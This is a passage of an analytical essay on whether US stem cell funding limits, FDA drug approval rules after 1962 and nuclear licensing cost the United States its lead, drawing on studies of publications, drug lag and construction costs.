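The drop in 2001 is hard to attribute to Bush's policy, because he announced it in August and a project in this field took about six months to a year to reach publication. Furman and colleagues therefore attribute the drop to uncertainty after the 2000 presidential election. If they are right, waiting for a decision did nearly as much harm as the decision itself. But many papers from early 2001 must have described work that scientists began before the election, when federal policy was becoming more generous, so something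 else may explain part of the drop.

Researchers at the top 25 American universities had almost caught up by the end of the period, but those at other institutions had not. The number of papers Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell significantly only in 2001. These findings support the view that scientists adapt, but also the worry that the best-connected ones adapt most easily. The national total can recover even if universities with fewer rich donors suffer a lasting loss.

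The result also depends on the comparison field. Furman and colleagues found similar results when they compared embryonic stem cell papers with neighbouring papers in the same journals. When they used research on adult and animal stem cells instead, the American shortfall was significant only in 2002 and 2003. They distrust the second comparison because scientists could switch from human embryonic cells to the other kinds, but switching would have made the shortfall look larger. Either the policy also discouraged other stem cell research, or American stem cell science was losing ground for another reason.

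### Why another study found no overall loss

In *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015) counted 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells published from 1999 to 2010. They concluded that the US funding limits had no significant effect on the total amount of American research in the field. American scientists contributed to 34% of the papers, the same as their share of papers on RNA interference and slightly more than their 29% share of papers on other stem cell research.

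Levine had reached a different conclusion from papers published through 2006. Americans wrote 36% of the papers that cited Thomson's discovery, but 47% of those that cited the founding paper on RNA interference and 46% of a broader sample of papers in molecular biology and genetics.

The two studies nearly agree on the American share for stem cells, at 36% and 34%, but for RNA interference one gives 47% and the other 34%. Part of this gap is probably due to the different periods they cover, since Levine's data stop in 2006 and those of Vakili and colleagues run to 2010. *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields* (Moon and Cho, 2014) found that the American share of RNA interference papers fell from 47% in 1998–2001 to 34% in 2006–2008, as other countries took up the technique. The policy may therefore have deprived the United States of an early lead that would have shrunk anyway.

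A total for the whole decade can also hide a brief setback. Vakili and colleagues counted only 42 papers on human embryonic stem cells published worldwide in the five years after Thomson's discovery, about 2% of the papers in their study. Even a severe American shortfall in those years would hardly change the total. They do see an early American lag in their data, and their result is compatible with a setback that was large for a few years and then mostly disappeared.

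The studies also count different things. Levine, like Furman and colleagues, counted papers that cited certain earlier discoveries, including some papers that did not use embryonic stem cells. Vakili and colleagues looked for papers about the cells. Levine assigned each paper to one country, while Vakili and colleagues credited the country of every author, so an American who helped on a British project raised the American share. The method of assigning countries probably matters less, because Furman and colleagues got similar results when they counted every paper with an American author.

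Moon and Cho show that the effect also depended on the type of work. The American share of papers on creating new cell lines, which Bush's policy targeted most directly, fell from 25% in 1998–2001 to 14% in 2002–2005, while the American share of papers on turning stem cells into other types of cell rose from 25% to 32%. Only 94 papers in eleven years concerned new cell lines, so a few laboratories could have caused the fall. Still, this pattern is what we would expect if scientists moved to work that NIH would fund.

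Countries with tighter restrictions did much worse. Vakili and colleagues identified ten, including Germany, France, Italy and Japan, where laws or cultural norms constrained the research. Together they produced 25% of the papers on RNA interference but only 11% of those on human embryonic stem cells. Levine found that France and Japan also underperformed in RNA interference, so stem cell rules can't explain the whole gap. But the contrast with the United States suggests that legal restrictions harm research more than limits on one source of funding do.

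For a few years the United States fell short of its potential in stem cell research, but it stayed ahead of the United Kingdom. British scientists contributed to 8% of the papers in Vakili and colleagues' count, less than a quarter of the American figure.

### Who replaced the federal money?

In California, democratic deliberation increased funding for stem cell research. In November 2004 the state's voters approved Proposition 71, which let the state borrow $3 billion for the research and created the California Institute for Regenerative Medicine to distribute it. This was about ten times what NIH spent on human embryonic stem cells under Bush's policy, although the institute also funded other kinds of stem cell research.

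State money came too late to start the recovery in American output, which began in 2004. The first state to fund research projects, New Jersey, did so in December 2005, and lawsuits held up California's bonds until 2007. State funding seems to have made more difference later. From about 2007, publications rose quickly in the states that had funded the research early and fell in those that never funded it. California eventually accounted for 30% of American publications on human embryonic stem cells and Massachusetts for 12%.

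Private donors acted sooner, giving about $50 million by 2006 to the Harvard Stem Cell Institute, which was founded in 2004. Furman and colleagues estimate that private funding for human embryonic stem cell research roughly matched public funding in the years after Bush's decision. Some of this money might have gone to other medical research if the federal government had funded stem cell research, so science as a whole probably gained less than these amounts.

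Britain and Singapore tried to recruit US-based scientists. Roger Pedersen of the University of California, San Francisco announced in July 2001, shortly before Bush's decision, that he was moving to the University of Cambridge. In 2006 the geneticists Neal Copeland and Nancy Jenkins left the US National Cancer Institute for Singapore, which offered freedom and generous funding. They returned to the United States about five years later. These few well-known moves don't amount to an exodus, and they don't show how many less famous scientists left or chose another field.

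Americans more often stayed at home and worked with people abroad than moved. Nearly 30% of American papers on human embryonic stem cells had foreign co-authors. American scientists in this field worked with colleagues in permissive countries 3.9 times as often as with colleagues in restrictive ones. In RNA interference and other stem cell research, the ratio was only 1.5. This is good evidence that stem cell rules affected where Americans looked for partners.

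Some smaller countries did increase their standing in the field. Levine found that Singapore's share of embryonic stem cell research was 8.8 times its share of molecular biology and genetics, and Israel's was 6.5 times. Both governments had long supported the work, so the two countries might have done well without American restrictions. But researchers in China, India and Brazil told an interviewer that American reluctance had given them an opportunity. Furman and colleagues used foreign growth as part of their benchmark. If foreign governments invested more because of American reluctance, the estimate overstates how much research the policy prevented in the United States.

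### Did the restrictions lead to reprogrammed cells?

In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka's group at Kyoto University announced that it had turned mouse skin cells into cells much like embryonic stem cells by adding four genes. In 2007 his group and Thomson's both did this with human cells. Making these induced pluripotent stem cells, or iPS cells, does not destroy an embryo, so they avoid the main moral objection to embryonic stem cell research.

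The evidence is weak that American restrictions prompted this discovery and so might have helped the field more than they harmed it. Yamanaka worked in Japan, began the project before Bush's decision, and made the first breakthrough with mice. Bush didn't direct NIH to pursue alternatives vigorously until 2007, after that breakthrough.

Moral concern may have played a part, though. Yamanaka has said that seeing a human embryo at a friend's fertility clinic reminded him of his daughters and made him want to find an alternative to using embryos. That concern did not depend on American law. Japan's own rules also slowed research on human embryonic stem cells, which gave scientists there a practical reason to want a substitute.

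The discovery of iPS cells also depended on embryonic stem cells. Yamanaka's group chose most of its candidate genes because they were important in mouse embryonic stem cells, and scientists later judged human iPS cells by comparing them with human embryonic ones. A complete ban on embryonic stem cell research might have delayed the discovery. American restrictions probably had more influence on how quickly scientists adopted iPS cells than on their discovery, since federal grants could pay for research on them without the limits on embryonic lines.

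### Who leads in treatments now?

By the end of 2021, scientists had registered 90 clinical trials using embryonic or induced pluripotent stem cells in 13 countries. The United States, Japan and China accounted for 70 of them, according to *Pluripotent Stem Cells in Clinical Setting* (Ilic and Ogilvie, 2022). *Pluripotent stem-cell-derived therapies in clinical trial* (Kirkeby, Main and Carpenter, 2025) identified 116 approved trials by December 2024, in which more than 1,200 patients had received cells.

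It is harder to say which of the three leading countries is ahead. *A comprehensive analysis of induced pluripotent stem cell (iPSC) production and applications* found 20 trials of iPS cell treatments in one database, eight of them in the United States and seven in China. But *Quality control and non-clinical testing of iPSC- and ESC-derived medicinal products*, which reviewed 50 reports from 2022 to 2024, found products in 13 trials in Asia, three in the United States and one in Europe. Both samples are small and may miss trials. Even the large American registry is incomplete, according to reNEW's *Clinical trials using human pluripotent stem cells worldwide* (2025), so Kirkeby and her co-authors had to check other national databases and contact the organisations running the trials.

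Japan is ahead in bringing iPS cell treatments to market. *Japan grants conditional, limited approval to a stem cell-based therapy for Parkinson's* (Jackon, March 2026) describes the approval of Amchepry, which replaces the dopamine-producing brain cells that Parkinson's destroys. In early October, doctors in Kyoto treated the first patient since the approval, according to News On Japan's *First Parkinson's Patient Receives iPS Cell Treatment at Kyoto University Hospital*. A week or so earlier, surgeons in Osaka had attached sheets of heart muscle made from iPS cells to a patient's heart, which News On Japan's *World's First iPS Cell Heart Surgery Performed in Osaka* calls the first practical use of the treatment.

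Japan's lead in approvals partly reflects its rules, so it is not proof of better science. Japanese regulators can let a company sell a regenerative treatment on early evidence while the company collects more. Amchepry's main trial treated only seven patients, and full approval depends on confirming the treatment's safety and effectiveness over the next seven years, as Cretalive's *Ιαπωνία* (2026) reports. An earlier Japanese product, HeartSheet, which used patients' own muscle cells, won conditional approval in 2015, but its maker later failed to prove that it worked.

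American researchers have some of the strongest clinical results. *Gene and Cell Therapy in Regenerative Medicine* calls type 1 diabetes a particularly informative test, because transplanted cells have to survive and respond to the body's needs. In a trial of zimislecel, a treatment from the Boston company Vertex, 10 of the 12 people who received a full dose no longer needed insulin after a year. The treatment grew out of research in Douglas Melton's laboratory at Harvard, which used private money to create new embryonic stem cell lines while Bush's funding limits were in place.

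Researchers also still use embryonic cells in trials for Parkinson's disease. *Parkinson's Disease Cell Transplantation Therapy* lists five trials, three of which use them: one in the United States and Canada, one in Sweden and Britain, and one in South Korea. The other two, in Japan and the United States, use iPS cells.

### What remains of the policy

These trials show no obvious sign that the 2001 policy made the United States lose its place among the leaders. The policy may still have delayed treatments, but trials today can't show how far scientists would have got with more federal money in 2002. It probably also left American research more concentrated in California and Massachusetts. California's voters approved another $5.5 billion for their agency in 2020, long after the federal restriction had ended.

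The ban on federal funding for research that destroys embryos predates Bush's 2001 policy and has outlasted it. NIH can fund research on embryonic cell lines in its registry, but other funders must pay to create them. In January 2026, NIH stopped accepting new lines into the registry while it asked whether scientists still needed embryonic cells (NIH, 2026). Like the 2001 policy, this allows federal support for existing lines but not new ones, although the registry now holds hundreds of lines.

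NIH's director called the pause temporary. The International Society for Stem Cell Research argued that it could disrupt clinical research on major neurological and metabolic diseases (Progress Educational Trust, *Stem cell society objects to human embryonic stem cell registry pause*). A federation of American biological societies also asked NIH to lift the pause (Randolph 2026, *FASEB Comments on NIH RFI on hESC Utility*). Scientists who want to use a new embryonic line can still look for private or state money, as they did after 2001, and many can now use iPS cells instead.

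## US drug approval after 1962: did slower review weaken the industry?

American drug law limits what companies may sell, whereas President Bush's stem cell policy limited what the government would pay for and lasted less than eight years. Since 1962 the law has required the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to judge a new medicine effective, as well as safe, before it goes on sale. Critics wanted Congress to repeal the tougher standards. *The Drug Regulatory System of the United States Food and Drug Administration*, an article defending the standards, reports the charge that they had jeopardised America's position in the worldwide development of new drugs.

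By the mid-1970s the critics had some evidence that patients were waiting longer for medicines and that companies were discovering fewer drugs per dollar of research. They also had some evidence that the United States was losing its share of the industry to foreign competitors, the only one of the three problems that would mean losing a technological race.

### What Congress added in 1962

A 1938 law required companies to show the FDA that a new drug was safe. If the FDA did not object within 60 days, the company could start selling it. Senator Estes Kefauver wanted to change the law mainly because he objected to the industry's prices and profits. Then thalidomide, a sedative that many women took for morning sickness, caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, most of them in Europe.

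Ceccoli (2002), in *Divergent Paths to Drug Regulation*, describes how Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, had kept thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly asking the manufacturer for more safety data. Some Americans still took it, because the law let companies hand out unapproved drugs for testing, and more than 1,200 American doctors had received it. Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris amendments that autumn, without the provisions on prices. They changed the law in four main ways:

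- Companies had to provide scientific evidence that a drug worked, as well as evidence that it was safe.
- Before testing a drug on people, a company had to give the FDA the results of animal tests and a plan for the human trials, which the FDA could stop.
- The FDA gained control over the claims companies made in advertisements for prescription drugs.
- Silence no longer counted as approval. A company had to wait until the FDA said yes.

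The average time the FDA took to approve a new compound rose from about seven months before the amendments to 27 months by 1967.

The new law's efficacy requirement was an odd response to thalidomide, which was dangerous rather than ineffective. Cato Institute's *Two Thalidomide Disasters* quotes two drug researchers who believe the FDA would have approved thalidomide even under the 1962 rules, because the animal tests of the time did not use the strain of rodent that would have revealed the danger. The FDA had also begun tightening its rules without Congress. *Determinants of National Pharmaceutical Competitive Advantage* (1983) points out that in August 1962 the agency used its existing powers to require animal tests before human trials. Some of the tightening would therefore have happened anyway, so a simple comparison of the years before and after 1962 overstates how much of it the amendments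 caused.

### Peltzman's estimate and its critics

University of Chicago economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known estimate of the damage. According to the economics website Econlib, he found that new drug introductions in the United States fell from an average of 43 a year in the decade before the 1962 amendments to 16 a year in the decade after.

Peltzman estimated how many new drugs companies would have introduced without the amendments by assuming that they introduce more when the market for drugs grows. He measured that growth by the number of prescriptions and by spending on doctors. He then estimated how the number of new drugs had varied with it from 1948 to 1962, and used that relationship to predict the number for later years. Companies introduced far fewer drugs than he predicted, and he attributed the whole shortfall to the amendments.

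The weakness of this method is that the shortfall includes the effect of everything else that changed after 1962. Thalidomide had made doctors warier of prescribing new drugs and companies warier of selling them. Safety tests had become more sophisticated and more expensive. The rapid discoveries of the 1950s may also have used up the easier opportunities. The economist Stanley Lebergott told Congress that even if the FDA's entire staff had "gone fishing", companies would have tried fewer risky drugs.

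Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the 1970s, pointed out that new drugs had also become rarer in Britain, France and West Germany, where the 1962 amendments did not apply. Grabowski (1976), in *Drug Regulation and Innovation*, gives two reasons why this doesn't rule out the amendments as a cause of the American decline. The European countries had tightened their own rules after thalidomide. American companies also accounted for around 40% of prescription drug sales in Britain, so if they developed fewer new drugs, British patients would get fewer too.

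The FDA also argued that the missing drugs were mostly minor and that companies were still introducing important drugs at a steady rate. Whether that was true depends heavily on who decides which drugs are important. In four FDA assessments from 1971 to 1974, the number of important drugs introduced in 1959 ranged from 4 to 21. In the 1971 assessment, important new drugs fell from 76 in the five years before the amendments to 41 in 1966–70. In the 1974 assessment, which Schmidt presented to Congress, they fell only from 22 to 20.

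Peltzman concluded from the judgments of hospitals, state agencies and the American Medical Association that at most about 10% of the drugs introduced before 1962 were ineffective. The law is therefore unlikely to have removed mainly useless medicines. But this doesn't fully answer the FDA, because a drug can work and still add little to similar ones already on sale.

Sales figures suggest that the United States lost useful drugs as well as trivial ones. New drugs introduced in 1957–61 accounted for 20% of American prescription drug sales, while those introduced in 1967–71 accounted for only 5.5%. If only minor drugs had been lost, the average new drug's market share should have risen sharply. Instead it stayed just under 0.1%. Sales are an imperfect measure of medical value, however, particularly since the amendments also restricted advertising.

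### Britain as a comparison

Peltzman's estimate had no comparison group. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978) used Britain as one. Britain had a strong drug industry and had suffered directly from thalidomide. It introduced safety reviews in 1963 but did not require formal proof that a drug worked until 1971. If science was running out of easy discoveries, British companies should have been affected too.

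The study compared the number of new drugs discovered and introduced in each country with what the industry there had spent on research about five years earlier. American spending per new drug rose from about $4.3 million in 1960–61 to about $26 million in 1966–70, in 1963 dollars, a sixfold increase. In Britain it rose from about $2.5 million to $6.9 million, not quite threefold. If American costs would otherwise have risen at the British rate, the amendments roughly doubled the cost of a new drug. More detailed calculations gave a factor of between 1.8 and 2.3.

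This estimate is much more believable than Peltzman's, and Grabowski and his co-authors chose assumptions that would tend to make it too low. They treated the whole British decline as unrelated to regulation, although Britain had tightened its rules a little and British companies also had to meet American requirements when they sold there. But they had British figures for only two years before the amendments, and if those years were unusually good, they could have distorted the comparison. They also counted an American discovery only once it was on sale in the United States, so a drug that an American company invented but sold only in London counted as a failure of American research, even though the research had succeeded and the drug just hadn't reached American patients.

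Britain's later experience supports the view that regulation was responsible. After Britain began to require proof of effectiveness in 1971, its research productivity fell by more than half, while American productivity fell by about a quarter. By 1970–74, developing a new drug cost eight times as much as in 1960–61 in the United States and almost seven times as much in Britain. American companies were at a disadvantage mainly while their rules were stricter than Britain's, and the gap nearly closed when Britain adopted similar ones.

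### Patients who waited

The harm to patients lasted longer. William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist, compared the medicines available in the United States and Britain in the early 1970s and found a drug lag, with many useful drugs reaching Britain first. British doctors prescribed some of these drugs widely and preferred them to any alternative for certain conditions. Many of the doctors he surveyed at a leading American teaching hospital had never heard of them.

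Wardell also concluded that Britain had suffered little harm from adopting drugs sooner, compared with the harm older drugs were already causing, and that the United States had on balance lost more than it gained from its caution. This was one expert's judgement, and it covered a period in which Britain happened to avoid another thalidomide. Because such disasters are rare, a regulator that prevents them may look needlessly strict over a single decade.

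The lag was still there in the next decade. Kaitin, Mattison and colleagues (1989), in *The drug lag*, examined drugs introduced between 1977 and 1987. Of these, 114 were introduced first in Britain and 41 first in the United States. The United States lagged Britain by an average of 1.9 years in both 1978–82 and 1983–87. The lag was longest for respiratory drugs, at 5.1 years. It was 3.2 years for heart drugs and for drugs for the brain and nervous system, 2.9 years for cancer drugs, 2.0 years for anaesthetics and painkillers and for digestive drugs, 1.4 years for hormonal drugs, and 0.8 years for drugs against infections.

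This pattern makes sense if having to prove effectiveness caused much of the delay. A company can usually tell within days or weeks whether an antibiotic has cured an infection, but it may need years to find out whether a heart drug keeps people alive. Some of the difference could also reflect companies' decisions to apply in Britain first when they expected a long US review.

Britain's regulator was also under less political pressure. Its decisions came from part-time committees of medical experts whose careers didn't depend on the outcome. FDA officials were full-time civil servants who answered to Congress, which mostly questioned approvals. In 1969 and 1970 congressional hearings examined FDA decisions on 38 drugs or types of drug, and only two of the hearings questioned a refusal. People harmed by an approved drug can testify, but people who would have benefited from an unavailable drug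 usually don't know it. Democratic oversight probably did slow approval in this case.

### Why foreign companies did not pull ahead

Between 1959 and 1978, the American share of sales by the world's major drug companies fell from 61% to 35%. This is weak evidence that regulation reduced the American lead, because the American share also fell from 66% to 32% in chemicals and from 90% to 32% in metals, which do not need FDA approval. European and Japanese industry had recovered from the war, and their domestic markets were growing faster.

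*Determinants of National Pharmaceutical Competitive Advantage*, which compiled these figures, still treats drugs as a special case, because the American share of the world's drug research had fallen much more than the country's share of research in other industries. But the American share of US patents fell less in pharmaceuticals than in industry as a whole. The evidence from the 1970s was consistent with regulation doing some harm to the industry's position, on top of a decline it didn't cause.

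The harm was limited because the FDA's main rule applies to every company that sells drugs in the United States, wherever it invents or makes them. Hoechst, a German company, and its American competitor Lilly both have to prove to the FDA that a drug works, so the wait for approval doesn't give foreign companies an advantage in the American market. By contrast, when officials in Frankfurt blocked Hoechst's insulin plant, they held back Hoechst but not Lilly.

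A rule like this can slow the whole industry without favouring foreign rivals if the market is too valuable for them to ignore. The American market in the early 1970s was about seven times the size of the British one. Companies might not bother to apply in a small country with the same rule. The FDA's rule may have been harder on foreign companies than on American ones, because for years the agency was reluctant to accept trials from other countries. European companies had to repeat their tests in the United States, and British ones often licensed their drugs to American companies instead.

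This reasoning has important exceptions. A company that earns 80% of its revenue in the United States loses four times as much from an American delay as a company of the same size that earns 20% there. The foreign company can also sell its drug elsewhere while it waits and spend the money on more research. The reasoning also applies only to rules about selling, because a rule about where or how companies do research affects only those that do it in that country. This distinction also matters for proposals to test AI models as the FDA tests medicines.

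The 1962 amendments included a rule of that sort, because companies now needed the FDA's permission to test a drug on people in the United States. Companies avoided the rule by testing drugs in other countries first. Grabowski cites a survey of the 15 largest American drug companies, which did almost no initial human testing abroad before 1966. By 1974 they first tested half of their new compounds abroad. The share of their research spending that went abroad rose from 5% in 1961 to 15% in 1974.

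American law also prohibited companies from exporting drugs that the FDA had not approved. A company that wanted to sell a new drug in Britain while it waited for the FDA therefore had to make it outside the United States. The ban drove factories abroad without protecting American patients. In 1986 Congress let companies export unapproved drugs to certain countries, through an act that *History of Federal Regulation* lists among the main federal drug laws.

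US drug companies had reasons besides slower review to expand overseas, including tariffs and faster-growing markets. In 1974 they still did about 85% of their research in the United States. They owned their foreign laboratories and factories, so most of the profits remained American. The country lost some jobs and some experience in running early trials, but it kept the companies.

### Small companies did worse than large ones

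National totals also hide differences between large and small companies. Thomas (1990), in *Regulation and Firm Size*, again compared the US with Britain and found that FDA regulation devastated the research productivity of smaller American drug companies. The largest companies lost only a little productivity, and apparently gained overall because they had fewer competitors and sold more.

Grabowski's earlier figures suggest the same thing. The number of companies introducing at least one new drug in the United States fell from 51 in 1957–61 to 23 in 1967–71. The four largest companies' share of new drug sales rose from 24% to 49%, although their share of all drug sales stayed at about 26%. In Britain, the four largest companies' share of new drug sales fell. More difficult science is unlikely to explain the American increase, since it should have favoured large companies in both countries.

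*Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?* studied 766 drugs that companies submitted to the FDA between 1979 and 2000, and attributed most of the large companies' advantage to two causes. Reviewers already knew these companies from earlier applications, and the FDA moved faster on the first drugs for a disease, when patients were pressing for a treatment. Neither cause requires the regulatory capture that opponents of regulation often suspect. But reviewers' familiarity with large companies puts newcomers at a disadvantage even if no one intends it.

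The American industry became stronger in the decades after it lost small companies, although their loss could have ended its lead if they had been making the important discoveries. *Pharmaceuticals and Biotechnology* (Cockburn, Henderson and colleagues, 1999) describes the industry as one of the few in high technology in which American companies still had an "indisputable lead". New biotechnology companies such as Genentech also appeared under the same approval rules that had badly hurt small companies in the 1960s.

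Cockburn and colleagues even include the strict approval rules among the causes of this success. A company that has to prove its drug works has more reason to understand why it works, and companies with that understanding were better prepared for the revolution in molecular biology. This is plausible but hard to test, because the industry had many advantages. Federal funding for the National Institutes of Health nearly tripled between 1970 and 1995 after inflation, patents were strong, venture capital was plentiful, and drug companies could charge more in the United States than almost anywhere else. The industry could have succeeded despite the rules. Either way, more than thirty years of strict approval rules had not caused a lasting competitive loss.

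### User fees and the end of the drug lag

In 1992, Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees, and the median review time then fell by more than half. The FDA used the money to hire more reviewers, and in return it had to aim to finish reviews within set times. Companies still had to prove that their drugs worked.

The drug lag then reversed. *The Impact of Price Regulation on the Launch Delay of New Drugs* (Danzon, Wang and Wang, 2003) cites research finding that companies usually launched new drugs first in Europe or Japan in the early 1990s, but mostly in the United States by the late 1990s. The reversal has lasted. By its own count, the FDA approved 50 new drugs in 2024 and was the first regulator in the world to approve 34 of them.

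Faster reviews don't fully explain the change, since other countries had by then adopted their own requirements for proof, and high American prices gave companies a reason to launch drugs in the United States first. But the change is further evidence that understaffing caused much of the delay. Congress had tolerated that delay for about thirty years, even though it was easy to fix.

European patients now often wait for drugs that have already been approved, because in most European countries a company must agree a price with the government before the health system will pay for a drug. In the late 1990s, the delay between approval and sale averaged more than nine months in Belgium, France and Greece. It averaged under two months in Germany, Britain and the United States, which did not set launch prices.

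Danzon and colleagues studied 85 drugs launched in Britain or the United States between 1994 and 1998. Companies launched 73 of them in the United States, 66 in Germany, 64 in Britain and only 13 in Japan. They generally launched later in countries where they could expect lower prices. A low price in one country can reduce what a company earns in others, because traders buy the drug there and resell it abroad, and other governments use the price as a benchmark. The company may therefore prefer to launch late or not at all.

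The drug company AstraZeneca funded this study and employed one of its authors, so it had an interest in the result. But the study also checked 29 drugs that the European Union had approved for sale in every member country at once, so differences in safety review couldn't explain why some countries got them later. The pattern for these drugs was much the same. Price controls, like slow approval, apply to foreign and domestic companies alike, and their most direct harm is to patients. They also save health systems money, and the study did not examine whether patients' health was worse overall.

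### China's approval reforms

China offers a recent test of what happens when a country speeds up a slow regulator. In 2015 its drug agency had a backlog of about 22,000 applications, and companies could wait a year or more for permission to begin a trial. The government hired several hundred more reviewers and cleared most of the backlog within a few years. In 2017 China joined the international body that sets common standards for drug testing. From 2018 a company could begin a trial if the agency raised no objection within 60 working days, and in 2025 the agency reduced the waiting period to 30 working days for some innovative drugs.

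Chinese drug development grew enormously over the same period. A Bloomberg analysis in July 2025 found that more than 1,250 innovative drugs from China had entered development in 2024, close to the American figure of about 1,440 and well ahead of the European Union's. In early 2026 China's regulator reported that it had approved 76 innovative drugs in 2025, up from 48 the year before. A drug that enters development may never become a useful medicine, and many Chinese companies work on the same few biological targets. But foreign companies are paying large sums for rights to Chinese drugs. In 2025 Pfizer agreed to pay $1.25 billion upfront for rights to a cancer drug from China's 3SBio.

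The reforms probably contributed a good deal. Investors have little reason to fund a new drug that will spend years in a queue. China's earlier delays were likely to hurt domestic companies most, because they tested their drugs in China and sold mainly there, while a foreign company could develop a drug elsewhere and bring it to China later. China's experience is better evidence for the critics of slow approval than anything in the American record.

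It is still difficult to say how much of the growth the reforms caused, because other changes that could have contributed happened within the same few years, and there is no comparable country without the reforms to measure against. Thousands of scientists had returned from American and European laboratories and companies. The government was subsidising biotechnology, and from 2018 the Hong Kong stock exchange let biotechnology companies without revenue sell shares. Trials were also cheaper in China, and its large hospitals could recruit patients quickly.

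China also kept premarket approval as it caught up. It adopted standards closer to the American ones and made decisions faster. Chinese companies still need FDA approval to sell in the United States, and in 2022 the FDA refused to approve the cancer drug sintilimab because its main trial had taken place only in China. Many Chinese companies now license their discoveries to American and European companies, which run the international trials and keep part of the profit.

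## Nuclear power licensing: did regulation end American construction?

The FDA's reviews delayed American and foreign drug companies alike, because both wanted to sell in the United States, whereas American nuclear licensing could delay only reactors built in the United States. If slow public decisions about each project can make a country lose its lead, nuclear power is a likely place to see it happen. The United States pioneered the technology, and France and South Korea both built early reactors to designs from the American company Westinghouse. American utilities then almost stopped ordering reactors in the mid-1970s, and the American industry has since lost much of its ability to build them.

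### Two permits for every reactor

In the early 1970s a utility needed two permits from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted nuclear power and regulated it. In 1975 a new agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), took over the regulation. The process had four steps:

1. The utility applied for a construction permit. The agency's staff and a committee of safety experts reviewed the design, and then a licensing board held a public hearing, even if nobody objected to the plant.
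2. The utility built until it had settled the final design, and then applied for an operating licence.
3. The staff and the committee reviewed the plant again, and opponents could ask for another hearing.
4. Once it had the licence, the utility tested the reactor and brought it up to full power.

*Nuclear Licensing* (Lochbaum, 2014) points out that opponents could legally challenge both permits. Environmental groups, towns and states did so, as did small utilities that wanted the agency to examine whether large utilities were gaining a monopoly.

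Hearings explain only part of the delay in licensing. *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power* (Montgomery and Quirk, 1978) compared applications for construction permits from 1966 and 1970. The average wait rose from 10.5 months to 37.7. It rose from 13.8 months to 40.8 when opponents contested the hearing, and from 8.7 months to 28.3 when nobody did, though the last figure is rough because only three of the 1970 applications in the comparison were uncontested. The agency was clearly slowing down for other reasons too. Utilities had ordered 52 reactors in 1966 and 1967, up from seven in 1965, and the staff could not keep up.

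Opponents may also have caused some of the delay in uncontested cases, because staff were more careful with reviews that someone might challenge. But opponents almost never stopped a plant at a hearing. Montgomery and Quirk knew of no case in which a licensing board had refused a licence.

### What Calvert Cliffs changed

Opponents had much more effect when they changed the rules for every plant at once. The National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in January 1970, required federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their decisions. The AEC's licensing boards could still ignore effects other than radiation if nobody raised them. Opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant, on Chesapeake Bay in Maryland, challenged this in court.

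Environmental groups won a challenge to the commission's licensing rules in July 1971, in *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. U.S. Atomic Energy Commission*. The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit ruled that the commission could not "sit back, like an umpire" while others argued, but had to weigh environmental harm itself at every important stage. This applied even to plants that utilities had begun building before the National Environmental Policy Act, if they did not yet have an operating licence.

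The AEC estimated that its new rules would directly affect 66 applications covering 97 reactors (Davis 2018, *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 3*). Each new project now needed a full environmental impact statement, which added about two years to the six that utilities already expected.

Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid*, which makes the most forceful case against the regulators, says that licensing then "ground to a halt for two years". Montgomery and Quirk's figures show a sharp slowdown instead. The AEC issued construction permits for 10 reactors in 1970, 4 in 1971, 8 in 1972 and 14 in 1973. More surprisingly, utilities ordered more reactors after the ruling than before it:

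| Year | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 15 | 1 |
| 1971 | 21 | 1 |
| 1972 | 38 | 5 |
| 1973 | 37 | 5 |
| 1974 | 33 | 11 |
| 1975 | 4 | 6 |
| 1976 | 3 | 10 |

Utilities may not have understood at first how much the new rules would cost them. But the shock of Calvert Cliffs alone doesn't explain why they stopped ordering reactors in 1975.

### Altering a half-built plant

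The ruling also added to the industry's existing problem of backfitting, which means changing a plant to meet a rule that appeared after its design was settled. The energy analyst Charles Komanoff counted 21 official guides to acceptable reactor design and construction in 1971, and 143 in 1978. In his account, quoted in the Institute for Progress' *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023), crews sometimes tore out finished work as a result, and a change to one system had a "ripple effect" on connected systems.

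If a new rule requires a pipe to follow a different route before construction starts, an engineer can redraw it in an afternoon. If a crew has already installed a beam in the new path, someone has to design a reinforced hole in the beam or reroute the whole system, an inspector has to approve the change, and other crews have to wait. At the Diablo Canyon plant in California, even a small conflict between two components needed a drawing and formal approval before anyone could fix it. The drawing and approval took days or weeks, and there were thousands of such changes.

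Some of the new rules dealt with real dangers. Designers had not considered earthquakes until a utility proposed a plant near the San Andreas fault, and they had similarly overlooked tornadoes. A regulator that learns of such a danger can hardly ignore it in plants already under construction, though it is much cheaper to learn of it before construction starts.

Delay also adds interest, and later delays add more because the utility has borrowed more by then. Suppose a utility borrows $200 million at the start of each year for five years, at 10% interest. It owes $1.34 billion when it finishes the plant. If it then waits two years for an operating licence, it owes another $280 million or so in interest, bringing its debt to $1.63 billion. Had it waited the same two years for its construction permit, before it borrowed, it would have paid almost no extra interest, although inflation might have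 raised its other costs.

For new projects, most of the Calvert Cliffs delay came before construction, when waiting cost less. But utilities with nearly finished plants had to keep paying interest, and some had to buy electricity elsewhere in the meantime.

### How much of the cost came from safety rules?

The US Energy Information Administration's 1986 study *An Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs* covered 75 plants that utilities began building between 1966 and 1977. In 1982 dollars, the cost per kilowatt of capacity rose from about $700 for the earliest plants to $3,100 for those begun in 1974 and 1975.

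About three-quarters of the increase was in overnight cost, which is what a plant would cost if it could be built in one night, with no interest to pay. Plants were using much more labour, material and equipment. Interest and rising prices during construction explained the other quarter. So the interest added by delay mattered less than the other problems at slow sites. Plants that took 1% longer to build had overnight costs about 1.2% higher, but the study could not establish whether new rules or poor management was to blame.

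It did find that overnight costs rose by about 9% for each year later that construction began, enough to double them in eight years, after allowing for the plant's size, its building time and several other factors. The authors presumed that this increase reflected the rules in force when construction started, partly offset by what the industry had learned. But it could also reflect anything else that changed over the same years.

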